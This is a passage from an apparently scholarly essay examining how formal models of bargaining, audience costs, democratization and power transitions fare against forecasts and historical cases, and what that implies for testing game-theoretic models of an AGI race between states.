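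Gilboa and colleagues observed that judgments of similarity can be tested only after someone fixes a rule for using them, and structured analogies supply such a rule. The method did better than the game theorists, even though it used no model of the parties' incentives. But no living official has taken part in a close analogy to an AGI race, so the 60 percent figure is not a guide to how well the method would work there.

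### Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, one of the modelers who replied to Walt, has made the best-known case that formal models can forecast. His bargaining model, from the 1980s, forecasts how a group will settle a disputed question. Experts on the country or organization place each party's position on a scale and estimate the party's influence and its salience, meaning how much it cares about the question. A party's weight is its influence multiplied by its salience. The example below uses invented numbers for a negotiation over AI rules, where 0 means no rules and 100 means the strictest proposal.

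| Party | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 0.9 | 27 |
| B | 20 | 25 | 0.4 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 15 | 0.6 | 9 |
| D | 80 | 20 | 0.8 | 16 |
| E | 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |

The model starts from the weighted median, the position at which the weights on either side balance. A and B together have 37 of the total weight of 72, just over half, so the median is B's position, 20. The computer then simulates rounds of bargaining, in which each party works out whether it would gain by pressing another to move, given the support each side could expect from the rest. Parties under strong pressure shift their positions, and the bargaining ends when no party expects to gain by continuing.

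The model's reputation for being right about 90 percent of the time comes from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which began using a commercial version called Policon in 1982. Stanley Feder, who worked on Policon at the agency, reported its results in a 1987 article, since declassified, in the CIA's in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. He gave a figure of about 90 percent for both Policon and the agency's traditional analyses. He claimed that Policon was more precise, because it predicted the exact outcome about twice as often, and that it turned out to be right when it disagreed with the analysts who had supplied its numbers.

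Outsiders can't check that claim from Feder's summary. They would need a complete list of the forecasts, with the date, inputs and scoring rule for each, and they would need to know how hard the questions were. For example, if governments kept their existing policy in 85 percent of the cases, someone who always forecast no change would be right 85 percent of the time without a model.

Outsiders can check the forecasts that Bueno de Mesquita published in advance. In a 1984 article on Iran, he identified Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani as the likely leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini, who died five years later. Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president. But people remember this forecast because it came true, so a fair test would score every forecast he published.

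Even a perfect record would not show how much the game contributed to the forecasts' accuracy, because much of the information in them comes from the experts who estimate the parties' positions and influence. A simple formula might do as well with the same estimates, and researchers can test this by comparing its forecasts with the model's.

### Simple averages in the European Union

Researchers on the European Union (EU) have made that comparison. For *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and colleagues interviewed people close to the negotiations over more than 60 legislative proposals, which raised more than 160 disputed issues. On each issue, the interviewees placed the national governments, the European Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100, estimated how much each cared, and placed the final decision on the same scale. The researchers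 put the positions and the estimates into rival models and measured how far each model's prediction was from the actual decision.

Some of the models were games that followed the EU's legal procedure step by step, with rules for who could propose, amend and block a law. Others represented informal bargaining, including one based on Bueno de Mesquita's model. The most accurate was a compromise model, which averages the parties' positions, giving more weight to parties with more influence and more interest in the issue. An unweighted average of the positions was almost as accurate, and beat most of the procedural games.

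One possible reason is that EU governments do compromise. They negotiate with one another constantly and prefer not to outvote a partner who cares a great deal. Another possible reason is that errors in the inputs tend to change an average less. In the invented example, the weighted average is about 41. If the experts overestimated how much B cares, and its salience is really 0.2 instead of 0.4, the weighted average rises only to 42, but the median jumps from 20 to 50 because A and B no longer hold half the weight. A model that described the bargaining correctly could therefore forecast worse than a crude average if it was more sensitive to errors in the data.

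So the EU results are better evidence about forecasting than about mechanisms. They also come from a setting very unlike a technology race, because EU decisions become law and courts can enforce them. In the RAND game, the problem arises because neither country can rely on the other to keep a promise. The researchers were also matching decisions that were already known rather than forecasting open ones.

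In *Game theory in practice*, Reinier van Oosten of Decide, a Dutch firm that models EU negotiations, blames failed forecasts on "non-rational emotions" such as hatred, which can lead people to act against their apparent interests. He may be right about some failures. But unless the modeler can say beforehand which negotiations such emotions will disrupt, this explanation is an after-the-fact repair of the kind Green and Shapiro complained about.

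### Forecasting failure and explanation

Clarke and Primo would say that none of this matters for a model meant only to explain. Green disagrees, suggesting that other uses of game theory may be ill founded if it can't forecast. Each position is right about some uses. A model meant to show how a war could start between two governments that both want to avoid one succeeds if its reasoning is valid. But the claim that a particular war started that way is about what happened, and forecasting could be relevant to it.

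A failed forecast counts clearly against a model's mechanism only when none of three other explanations accounts for the failure. The first is that the analyst guessed the wrong equilibrium. In the RAND game with a harm of 15, restraint and a race are both equilibria, so an analyst who forecast restraint and then saw a race would have no reason to reject the game. The second is that the inputs were wrong, as in the EU example. The third is that the outcome depended on something nobody outside could see, as Gartzke argued about war.

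The objection that models forecast poorly is harder to answer when they are used to give advice. Someone who recommends verification because it will help two countries hold back is forecasting what will happen if governments change something. A model can be poor at forecasting outcomes and still be right about the effects of such a change. Similarly, a doctor may be unable to say which patients will have a heart attack but know from trials that a certain drug makes one less likely. Nobody has run equivalent trials for race models. Green's experiments tested only forecasts of what the parties would decide, not of how their decisions would have differed if the conflict had been different.

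Researchers could use simulated interaction to test a comparative static of the RAND game directly. They could give some groups of role-players a rivalry in which each side can verify what the other is doing, give other groups the same rivalry without verification, and count how often players in each condition hold back. However, students playing ministers may not behave as ministers would, a problem that also affects AI wargames.

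Alvin Roth, Erev and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, propose a more forgiving standard. They argue that enough data will reject almost any general theory of behavior, and that it is more useful to ask how closely the theory approximates behavior on average. They measure this by the number of earlier plays of a game that someone would have to observe for the average of those plays to forecast as well as the theory. A theory worth five observations adds little for a game that people have already played a thousand times, but it would be valuable for one that nobody has played. The race to AGI has no earlier plays to average, so even a weak model of it could be useful. However, calculating the measure requires data on many plays of similar games, and those data are missing for such races.

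An adviser who gives up on formal models still has to forecast, usually by relying on expert judgment. In the study by Green and Armstrong, experts who used their judgment without a structured method were right 32 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the game theorists. Sceptics who cite Green's results against race models should be equally wary of a historian's or an official's unaided judgment about what Washington and Beijing will do.

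## Whether historical evidence can count against a model

If historical evidence can count against a formal model, there should be examples of it doing so. Two likely examples are the audience cost model of international crises and the model of democratization as a struggle over wealth. Both were very influential, and both describe how leaders reason. In 2011 and 2012, political scientists compared each model with dozens of historical cases and found much less support than they would expect if the models were right. Defenders of both models replied, some more convincingly than others.

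### How a public threat is supposed to work

James Fearon presented the audience cost model in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In the model, two states are in a dispute, and neither knows how willing the other is to fight. Each can concede, attack or escalate. A leader who escalates in public and then gives in loses what was in dispute and also incurs audience costs at home, which grow as the crisis goes on.

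A government that would lose 10 by conceding and 30 by fighting would rather concede. But if it publicly threatens war, and the penalty for backing down is 25, it would lose 35 by conceding, so it would rather fight. An opponent that sees this should give way if it prefers that to fighting. The threat is also evidence that the government is probably fairly willing to fight, because one that would lose 60 by fighting has more to fear from making the same threat. But if both governments commit themselves before either learns how committed the other is, they may end up in a war that both wanted to avoid.

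Fearon suggested that the penalty is larger in democracies. He therefore expected democracies to bluff less, back down less and win more of their crises against authoritarian states.

### Four crises that should have been easy

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, argue that the mechanism matters only if four things are true. Leaders must want to tie their own hands. The public must care whether a leader keeps a threat, apart from whether it likes the policy, and this concern must be distinct from a general concern for national honor. The foreign opponent must understand how the penalty works. The best evidence for the theory would be a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and not following through. They found no clear case of this.

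They used a catalog by Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld to look for crises since 1945 in which a democracy had threatened an authoritarian state. They coded the American crises by the clarity of the threat, any show of force and the outcome, surveyed other democracies' crises less formally, and checked a second dataset for crises they had missed. For close study they chose cases that should have been easy for the theory to explain, because the ultimatum was unmistakable or because domestic politics seemed to have left the leader unable to back down.

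The Suez crisis of 1956 comes closest to a direct test. After Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal, Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt. They then demanded that both armies pull back from the canal within 12 hours and that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but stopped within a week when the United States threatened to cut off British access to dollars.

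In a September poll, 49 percent of Britons disapproved of giving Egypt such an ultimatum and 34 percent approved. So the government made a threat that the public disliked and then failed to enforce it. Yet a few days after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the situation. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. His critics on the left objected to the use of force, and those on the right had wanted war before the ultimatum. Eden did use some force, so voters may not have regarded the threat as empty. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain argued that the half-hearted operation had carried out the threat.

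President Jimmy Carter lost support after threatening Iran. In April 1980 he warned of military action if Iran did not free the American diplomats it was holding hostage, and a rescue attempt failed a week later. But in January, 58 percent of Americans had already wanted stronger action. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that Carter's actions had fallen short of his threats, though the lack of complaints is weak evidence because no pollster asked about this.

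The 1962 border war between India and China seems to fit the theory better. In 1959 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his government's uncompromising letters to China, and some scholars think the resulting public anger kept him from compromising. Snyder and Borghard argue that Nehru was hawkish all along, and that he ordered troops forward at the end of 1960, when public interest had died down. Nehru reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he agreed to swap territory. Snyder and Borghard dismiss this remark as "disingenuous" because he seemed politically secure. They may be wrong, but the remark still does not clearly support the theory, because Indian voters might have punished any leader who gave up land, whether or not he had made threats.

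The Cuban missile crisis provides the most mixed evidence. In September 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union not to put offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that it had done so, he told his advisers that he should have said the United States didn't care. He thought that doing nothing would increase the risks because the United States had said it would not accept the missiles. Snyder and Borghard accept that Kennedy and his advisers worried about the consequences of an empty threat, though it is unclear whether he meant consequences at home or abroad. They add that pressure from a hawkish public had led him to issue the warning.

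They found little sign that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought about the penalty Kennedy would face at home in the way the theory requires. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told him that the missiles would cause "a political explosion" in the United States, but Khrushchev went ahead.

Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in *Audience Costs* (2012), a study of about a dozen great-power crises that involved a democracy and did not end in war. He argued that democratic leaders prefer to keep their options open, that their opponents pay little attention when they do commit themselves, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. By excluding crises that ended in war, he left untested Fearon's prediction that war sometimes results when both sides have committed themselves too firmly to back down.

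### Penalties that leaders avoid

Leaders who would be punished most severely for an empty threat have the most reason not to make one, so historians are least likely to see the most severe punishments. Kenneth Schultz described this selection problem in 2001.

An invented example shows how much it can distort the record. Suppose a successful bluff is worth 20 to a leader, and a failed one brings a penalty of either 10 or 50. If the penalty is 10, bluffing is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above one in three. If it is 50, the chance must be above five in seven. Suppose also that the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent across opportunities to bluff. Opponents will call a leader's bluff in about 22 percent of opportunities if the penalty is low, and in about 4 percent if it is high. If leaders facing low and high penalties were equally common, a historian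 who collected failed bluffs would find more than five small penalties for every large one.

Snyder and Borghard think scholars make too much of this selection problem. The mechanism works only if leaders risk punishment, and leaders sometimes fail to carry out their threats, as at Suez. Selection also hides only some of the evidence. If audience costs make threats succeed, opponents who gave way should have considered what the threatening leader would suffer for backing down. Selection leaves these successful threats in the record, so the lack of such reasoning in Moscow in 1962 counts against the theory even though Kennedy never incurred those costs.

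In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, Gartzke and Lupu argue that leaders have good reason not to write down plans to use public anger as a bargaining tool, because a public that knew of such a plan would be less likely to cooperate. Leaders may not even be fully aware of their own motives. Gartzke and Lupu conclude that a lack of documents is weak evidence about whether leaders use audience costs. This is a strong objection to judging Kennedy's or Carter's intentions from the archives. It is weaker against the 1956 opinion polls, and against evidence from the opponent's side, because Khrushchev had no similar reason to hide what he thought of American voters. Gartzke and Lupu accept that the evidence in both studies weighs against the theory, but they deny that either study tested Fearon's argument directly.

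### Slantchev's defense

*Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (Slantchev 2012) defends Fearon's model against Trachtenberg and lists its main premises. Backing down must carry an extra cost, which grows as the crisis escalates and can become large enough to make war preferable. Leaders must have no other way to coerce the opponent, and the threat must not make it more costly for the opponent to give in. None of these premises is about democracy. Fearon had called the link to democracy a "plausible working hypothesis", so Slantchev thinks that evidence about democracies does not bear on the model itself.

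He is right about the mathematics. But the claim about democracies was one of the main reasons political scientists cared about the model, and they have used it to explain why democracies win wars, keep their alliances and seldom fight one another. Without that claim, the model implies that penalties of the right kind, if they exist, make threats more effective. Hardly anyone disputed that, and no historical case could refute it.

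Slantchev also accuses Trachtenberg of contradicting himself by claiming both that leaders avoid public commitments because these would tie their hands and that their opponents ignore such commitments. However, both claims could be true. A prime minister may know what voters would do to a leader who backed down, while a foreign dictator who has never faced an election may not. The penalty would then be real but useless for bargaining, which would count against the theory.

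Slantchev's objections to particular cases are stronger. In some of Trachtenberg's crises, such as the dispute over Morocco in 1905, neither side pursued tactics that risked war, so the model should not apply. Slantchev also finds support for the theory in Trachtenberg's own evidence. In a second dispute over Morocco, in 1911, the German foreign minister deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling, and his government then suffered heavy political damage for a settlement that looked like a humiliation. Slantchev also complains that Trachtenberg treats the sources inconsistently, giving weight to a Russian ambassador's lack of concern about British opinion in 1878 but dismissing Gromyko's concern about American opinion in 1962.

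Slantchev nevertheless agrees that other factors explain the outcomes of many crises better than audience costs do, and he had earlier doubted that leaders can often use audience costs in practice. So he and Trachtenberg disagree more about whether this limited importance is a fault in the model than about how much audience costs matter.

### Experiments with voters and adversaries

Survey experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers can show people the empty threats that real leaders avoid making. In a 2007 study, Michael Tomz described a hypothetical crisis to Americans. Some read that the president had stayed out of it, and others that the president had made a threat and then backed down. The second group disapproved of the president more, even when Tomz took their views on the policy into account. Many complained of inconsistency, lost credibility or incompetence. Matthew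 Levendusky and Michael Horowitz later found that the penalty is much smaller if the president can justify backing down by citing new information.

Snyder and Borghard object that the format of these surveys draws attention to the broken threat when news coverage might not. The experiments therefore show that voters can react as the theory requires, but the Suez polls suggest that they may not when they have other things to consider.

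Until recently, nobody had used this method to test whether people in the threatened country notice the penalty. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that a foreign country objected to an American military base in a neighboring state. In some versions the foreign country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in others the leader made no threat. The table shows how the threat changed their answers, in percentage points.

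| Effect of the threat | Democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Share who think the leader's own people approve, after the leader does nothing | −27.1 | −30.0 |
| Share who think an attack is likely, before they know the outcome | +21.8 | +23.7 |

Respondents expected a leader's own people to punish an empty threat, which supports the premise that Khrushchev's behavior had called into question. But they expected dictators to be punished as much as elected leaders. Takei and colleagues' p-value for this comparison (0.579) implies a margin of error of roughly 10 points. An extra penalty for elected leaders of up to about 7 points is therefore possible, but a much larger one is unlikely.

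The result for threats is less informative than it looks, because anyone who hears a country threaten an attack is likely to consider an attack more probable, whatever they believe about its domestic politics. The respondents were also ordinary citizens who had just read a short, clear description of what the leader had said and done. A government in a crisis has to work this out from ambiguous statements while dealing with many other things.

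### Inequality and democracy

The models of democratization start from an argument about taxes that Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard formalized in 1981. If a society taxes everyone at the same rate and shares the revenue equally, people with below-average incomes gain at the expense of people with above-average incomes. In an unequal society, most people earn less than the average, so a majority of voters will want redistribution.

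Carles Boix's *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) and Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) use this argument to explain why rulers give people the vote. The table uses invented numbers for three societies of five people, each with an average income of 40. Democracy brings a 30 percent tax. Organizing costs each poor person 2, and suppressing the poor costs the richest person 20.

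| Incomes | Gain to the middle person | Loss to the richest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 30, 35, 45, 65 | 1.5 | 7.5 | The poor do not organize |
| 20, 20, 30, 40, 90 | 3 | 15 | The poor organize and the rich accept democracy |
| 10, 10, 20, 30, 130 | 6 | 27 | The poor organize and the rich suppress them |

The more unequal a country is, the more the poor want democracy and the more the rich fear it. Acemoglu and Robinson expect transitions to democracy mainly at intermediate levels of inequality, as in the table. Boix thinks they are most likely where inequality is low, because the rich have the least to lose, and where the rich can move their wealth out of reach. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich can't just promise to share their money, because the poor know that such a promise may not outlast the unrest, whereas democracy is hard to reverse. Both models imply that very unequal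 democracies are fragile, because the rich have good reason to support a coup.

### Coding every transition

In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman (2012) examined every transition to or from democracy between 1980 and 2000 in two standard datasets. They wrote a short history of each and judged whether it had happened in the way the models describe. They counted a transition to democracy as a case of distributive conflict if poorer groups or their representatives threatened the rulers' hold on power, at least partly over redistribution, and the rulers appeared to give way because repression was becoming too costly. The evidence that rulers gave way for this reason was usually that mass protest came before the concessions.

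Haggard and Kaufman deliberately counted doubtful cases in the models' favor. For example, they classified Niger as distributive conflict even though the main protesters, civil servants and students who opposed budget cuts, were better off than most of the population.

| | First dataset (Cheibub and colleagues) | Second dataset (Polity IV) |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions to democracy | 65 | 57 |
| With distributive conflict | 36 (55%) | 33 (58%) |
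| After removing ambiguous cases | 19 (29%) | 20 (35%) |

The last figure comes from subtracting the 13 ambiguous cases that Haggard and Kaufman list, though their text gives about 31 percent. Many of the other transitions happened in other ways. American troops removed the government of Panama in 1989, and General Stroessner's own deputy overthrew him in Paraguay the same year. The Turkish army returned power to civilians in 1983 after crushing its opponents and giving itself a veto over important policies.

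Inequality did not seem to matter much either. If it made no difference, about a third of the transitions should have taken place in the most unequal third of developing countries. The actual share was about 29 percent on two measures of inequality and about 34 percent on another. Most of the transitions in very unequal countries involved distributive conflict, although both models imply that elites there should usually have chosen repression.

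The results for the collapse of democracy are more surprising, because statistical studies had supported the models. Christian Houle found that inequality makes democracies more likely to fail, and Haggard and Kaufman confirmed this with another measure of inequality. But they found that only two of the seven collapses in countries with high inequality by Houle's measure fitted the mechanism. In Bolivia in 1980, a right-wing officer seized power after a left-wing candidate won an election. In Burundi in 1996, a Tutsi-led coup overthrew a government drawn from the poorer Hutu majority. Measures of income inequality hardly capture the conflict between these two groups.

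The other five happened differently. Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana with support from unions and left-wing students. President Fujimori closed Peru's congress with wide support among the poor, while some business leaders at first objected. In Nigeria, Thailand and Sierra Leone, Haggard and Kaufman found that conflict between rich and poor was not central. So a model can correctly predict that two things occur together even if its explanation is wrong.

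A score of two out of seven counts more heavily against the redistributive models the more matching cases they predict, but they don't specify a number. Suppose that under a rival explanation a quarter of such collapses would look like a defense of wealth. If the redistributive models imply 70 percent, the score is about 12 times as likely under the rival as under them. If they imply 50 percent, it is less than twice as likely. The result also depends on the dataset. Among collapses at all levels of inequality, 21 percent fit the elite mechanism in the first dataset and 40 percent in the second.

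One prediction fit the evidence better. *A Theory of Political Transitions*, an earlier article by Acemoglu and Robinson, implies that regimes change more often in recessions, because both rich and poor then have less to lose from political turmoil. Across the 19 collapses in the first dataset, the economy shrank by an average of 1.6 percent in the year of the collapse. But many explanations predict this, including simply that governments lose support in hard times, so it is only weak evidence for the model.

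### Boix's reply and the later revisions

Boix replied in 2013 that much earlier democratizations were the right test. As Lorentzen and colleagues summarize his argument, the link between inequality and democracy mattered more then and is easier to observe, whereas other influences obscure it in the later period. This argument has some merit. The end of the Cold War changed how foreign powers treated dictators, and in several of Haggard and Kaufman's own cases, foreign troops or aid donors were decisive. The examples that first inspired Acemoglu and Robinson also came from nineteenth-century Europe and early twentieth-century Latin America.

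But neither book had limited its claims to that period. Boix offered a general theory of political transitions and tested it partly on data from 1950 to 1990, with weak results. Acemoglu and Robinson used South Africa and Singapore as illustrations. Readers had no reason to think that Brazil in 1985 was outside the theory's range until someone studied cases like it.

Acemoglu and Robinson changed their account of the mechanism. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013) found that democracy increases tax revenue but has no consistent effect on inequality, which even tends to rise after democratization in countries where land is very unequally distributed. They suggest that the rich may capture a democracy, or that its policies may mainly benefit the middle class. This is a real concession because in the original models the rich resist democracy for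 fear that it will redistribute their wealth, and that fear looks less reasonable if democracy often doesn't. Stanford CDDRL (2026), a research center on democracy and development, now concludes from recent research that democracy alone does not bring redistribution.

Lacher and Wamsley (2023) are more critical of these changes. They argue that Boix has moved back toward the older idea that economic development produces democracy, and that Acemoglu and Robinson now tell a broad story about the rise of liberty. They also think the redistributive models have lost much of their power to explain transitions in either direction.

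### Refinement or escape

Modelers may change a model when historical cases contradict it, and the change can improve the model. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging such changes by whether they lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be right. A change that only accounts for the contradictory cases is the kind of after-the-fact repair that Green and Shapiro criticized.

Leventoglu (2014) made a change of the better kind by adding social mobility to a model of democratic transition. In the revised model, societies with the same level of inequality can develop differently, because a middle class that feels secure about its future may side with the rich, while one that fears losing its position has more reason to support a revolt. This prediction could be wrong, and researchers can test it in countries that Leventoglu did not have in mind.

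Boix's restriction to earlier periods could be improved in the same way. If foreign pressure explains why the mechanism is hard to see after 1980, the mechanism should be easier to see in recent transitions where foreign pressure was weak. Mexico in 2000 is some evidence against this, since the main challenge to the ruling party came from business elites and a party that wanted less redistribution. The restriction also implies that when nineteenth-century governments extended the vote, ministers should have worried about unrest and the cost of suppressing it. The narrower theory is respectable if Boix's defenders accept these tests, but not if they find a new reason to exclude each unfavorable case.

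Slantchev's objection to using the Moroccan crisis of 1905 as evidence passes this kind of test easily. The model had always concerned crises in which leaders risk war, so anyone could have excluded the case before knowing how it ended. His treatment of leaders who avoid threats is more doubtful. He takes their caution as a sign that they fear audience costs, which is consistent with the theory. But if leaders who make threats are using audience costs and leaders who stay quiet are avoiding them, no behavior can count against the theory. The leaders' reasoning still could. Silence supports the theory if leaders feared that voters would hold them to a threat, but not if they feared provoking the opponent.

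Even if a restriction is defensible, we can no longer rely on the model for the cases its defenders exclude. If Boix's theory applies mainly to the distant past, it is not much help in judging whether an unequal dictatorship will become democratic today. Advice based on audience costs has the same problem. Snyder and Borghard worry that future leaders will learn from political scientists that a democracy can safely get its way by publicly committing itself to fight.

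Evidence against a model can also show which part of it to replace. Dan Slater, Benjamin Smith and Gautam Nair found that in Southeast Asia the army is not a reliable ally of the rich, and that many governments there are too weak to redistribute much wealth. Lorentzen and colleagues point out that a modeler could use these findings to build a new model with an independent army or a limit on redistribution. A statistical study that found no link between inequality and democracy would not have suggested either change.

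Defenders of AI race models will face the same choices if the history of weapons programs conflicts with their models. It would count against the one-shot RAND game, for example, if one of two evenly matched countries had accelerated a dangerous program while the other knowingly held back for years. A defender could say that the cautious country must have cared less about winning, but that would be another after-the-fact repair. A defender could instead say that the game applies only when the winner's haste alone causes harm, and that this case was different. Historians could check that claim, because if it were true, we would expect officials in the cautious country to have argued that a second hasty program would add to the danger.

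## Which historical cases are fair tests

It is better to choose test cases before seeing the results, because a modeler who chooses them afterward can make almost any model appear to fit. Political scientists disagree about how to choose them. Some want cases picked without regard to their outcomes, while others think that tests of a mechanism often need cases with a particular outcome.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) is the best-known warning against choosing cases by outcome. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), found that all five governments tightly controlled workers, and concluded that repressing labor helps a poor country grow. They had not checked whether slow-growing countries repressed workers just as much. Geddes scored developing countries on a scale from 1 (free unions and regular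 strikes) to 4 (unions banned or wholly controlled, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Across a broad sample, repression accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in growth, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

The same mistake can be harder to spot when all the cases come from one region. Among the East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. But East Asia grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, against 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing that region came close to choosing cases for their high growth. Similarly, someone who takes every case from the Cold War may be choosing cases for their arms races.

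The usual test cases for AI race models are famous because somebody raced. A historian who studied only those would probably find fear of a rival in all of them, but could not tell whether governments that held back were just as afraid. The historian would also overestimate how often rivalries lead to races. Suppose there were 20 rivalries over dangerous technologies and only six led to a race. If historians remember all six races but only two of the 14 quiet cases, 75 percent of the remembered cases will be races, when the true rate is 30 percent.

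### Choosing cases that separate two models

Lorentzen and colleagues' advice seems to conflict with this. They recommend cases that match a model's assumptions as closely as possible, and they allow researchers to choose cases based on their causes or outcomes if that helps distinguish the model from competing ones. Their example compares Dunning's model of oil and democracy with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, which leaves oil out.

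| Inequality apart from oil | Oil or similar wealth | Do the rich fear redistribution? (Acemoglu and Robinson) | Do the rich fear redistribution? (Dunning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No | No |
| Low | High | No | No |
| High | Low | Yes | Yes |
| High | High | Yes | No |

The models' predictions differ only in the last row. A researcher who drew countries at random might spend years on cases from the first three rows and learn nothing about which model is better. Dunning's evidence about Venezuela's calm upper class was useful because Venezuela belongs in the last row.

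AI race models can be compared in the same way. The RAND game and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* differ on whether a large shared harm can deter a race, so they can be tested against each other only on rivalries in which governments believed the danger was grave.

Some cases also leave better records than others. Lorentzen and colleagues point out that German leaders whose jobs were safe in 1917 would have had no reason to discuss what they might do if their jobs were at risk. Likewise, a government that never received news about its rival's weapons program is unlikely to have left a memo about how it would react.

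The two rules conflict less than they appear to because they apply to different claims. Geddes asks whether a cause and an outcome go together, which a researcher can't learn from cases that all share the outcome. Lorentzen and colleagues ask whether a mechanism was at work, which one well-documented case can show. But if a researcher picks a case because the mechanism should be easy to see there, the case can't show much about how common the mechanism is. If the model fails in such a case, that is strong evidence against it, but success only shows that the mechanism can operate. To argue that technology rivals usually race, a researcher still has to follow Geddes's rule.

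### Allison's sixteen power transitions

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, has made the most influential claim of this kind about the United States and China. He borrows from the ancient Greek historian Thucydides the idea that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. According to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, the online version of his list, there have been 16 such rivalries in the past five hundred years, and 12 ended in war.

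That number depends on which cases are on the list. MacDougall (2017), in *Destined for War*, a review of Allison's book of the same name, notes that the count was 11 of 15 until 2014, and that Allison later replaced one peaceful case with another. The project's website also listed 14 cases that the project might add, only half of which had led to war. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, recalculates the number with those cases added, and counts the recent cases separately. The last column below gives the chance of seeing at least that many wars if war and peace were equally likely.

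| List | Cases | Wars | Share | Chance if the odds were even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2012 to 2014 | 15 | 11 | 73% | 6% |
| Allison, from 2015 | 16 | 12 | 75% | 4% |
| Possible additions | 14 | 7 | 50% | 60% |
| Both lists together | 30 | 19 | 63% | 10% |
| Since about 1950 | 7 | 1 | 14% | 99% |

Hanania writes that 12 wars in 16 cases would pass a conventional significance test if the method were sound. That result passes narrowly, on a one-sided test, but neither the earlier list nor the combined list would pass.

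Coding choices also affect the results. The project counts a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year, but it has no fixed rule for how long a rivalry lasts. The rivalry between the Hapsburgs and the Ottoman Empire includes wars from 1526 to 1699. If any pair of powers had a 10 percent chance of starting a war in each decade, the chance of at least one war would be 83 percent in a rivalry of 17 decades and only 19 percent in a rivalry of two. The cases also overlap. The Hapsburgs appear in three of the first four, and France sought an Ottoman alliance in one of those conflicts to help it in another, so these cases are hardly independent evidence.

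Not every choice favors Allison's conclusion. The list is supposed to start in 1500, but its first case is a rivalry between Portugal and Spain that ended peacefully with a treaty in 1494. Dropping it would raise the share of wars to 80 percent. But the rules for selecting cases leave too much room for judgment. When NYU students and faculty repeated the exercise with what they describe as the same question, variables, method and literature, they found 21 cases instead of 16. They kept 18 after removing those driven mainly by religion or dynastic succession.

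The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* argues that selection bias does not arise in Allison's project because the project tried to include every case rather than a sample. This would be a good argument if people agreed on which cases belong in the full set. But the project concedes on the same page that there is no agreed measure of national power, and it was still looking for more cases.

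Hanania mainly objects that Allison picks countries that were already antagonists. He compares this to finding the most aggressive people in a bar, seeing how often they fight, and drawing conclusions about any two strong people. When the United States took over France's role in Indochina, for example, neither tried to stop the other, and the case is not on Allison's list. The list leaves out rising powers that nobody resists, which makes war look more likely than it is.

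Allison agrees that 16 cases are too few to establish a law. Hanania quotes his reply that the aim was "not to propose iron laws or create a data set for statisticians", which is reasonable for a book of historical comparisons. But Allison also wrote in the *Atlantic* that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China "is more likely than not". That is a claim about frequency, so readers are entitled to ask how he chose the cases.

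Even a perfect list of power transitions would not test an AI race model, because these models predict haste in developing a technology and most of them leave out war. MacDougall notes that Allison's list records "no war" for both Britain's accommodation of the United States around 1900 and the Cold War, in which the two sides competed in every way short of fighting each other directly. In a race model, these would be opposite outcomes.

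### Candidate cases for AI race models

Most small models of an AI race assume some combination of five things: there are two rivals, only one can win, haste by either side endangers both, the rivals have similar payoffs, and they hold the same beliefs about the benefits and dangers. The table gives rough scores for the cases that writers on AI are most likely to use. Historians could dispute several of the scores.

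| Case | Two rivals | One winner | Harm shared by all | Similar payoffs | Shared beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-German naval race before 1914 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Atomic bomb, to 1949 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Missile gap, late 1950s | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Limits on anti-ballistic missiles, 1972 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
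| Recombinant DNA, 1970s | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Technologies that states never pursued | Varies | Usually no | Varies | Seldom known | Seldom known |

No case in the table has a clear "yes" for one winner. Navies and missile forces grow gradually, and the country that comes second still gets its ships. Even the atomic bomb gave the United States a monopoly for only four years. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the loser has no prospect of control, so a defender of that model could fairly reject every case. The problem is less serious for the RAND game, which needs only a gap in value between first and second place.

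The condition "harm shared by all" is also hard to satisfy. War between Britain and Germany would have hurt both, but building a battleship too quickly did not endanger the other side in the sense used in the models. Biological weapons and recombinant DNA fit better, because an escaped germ can infect anyone.

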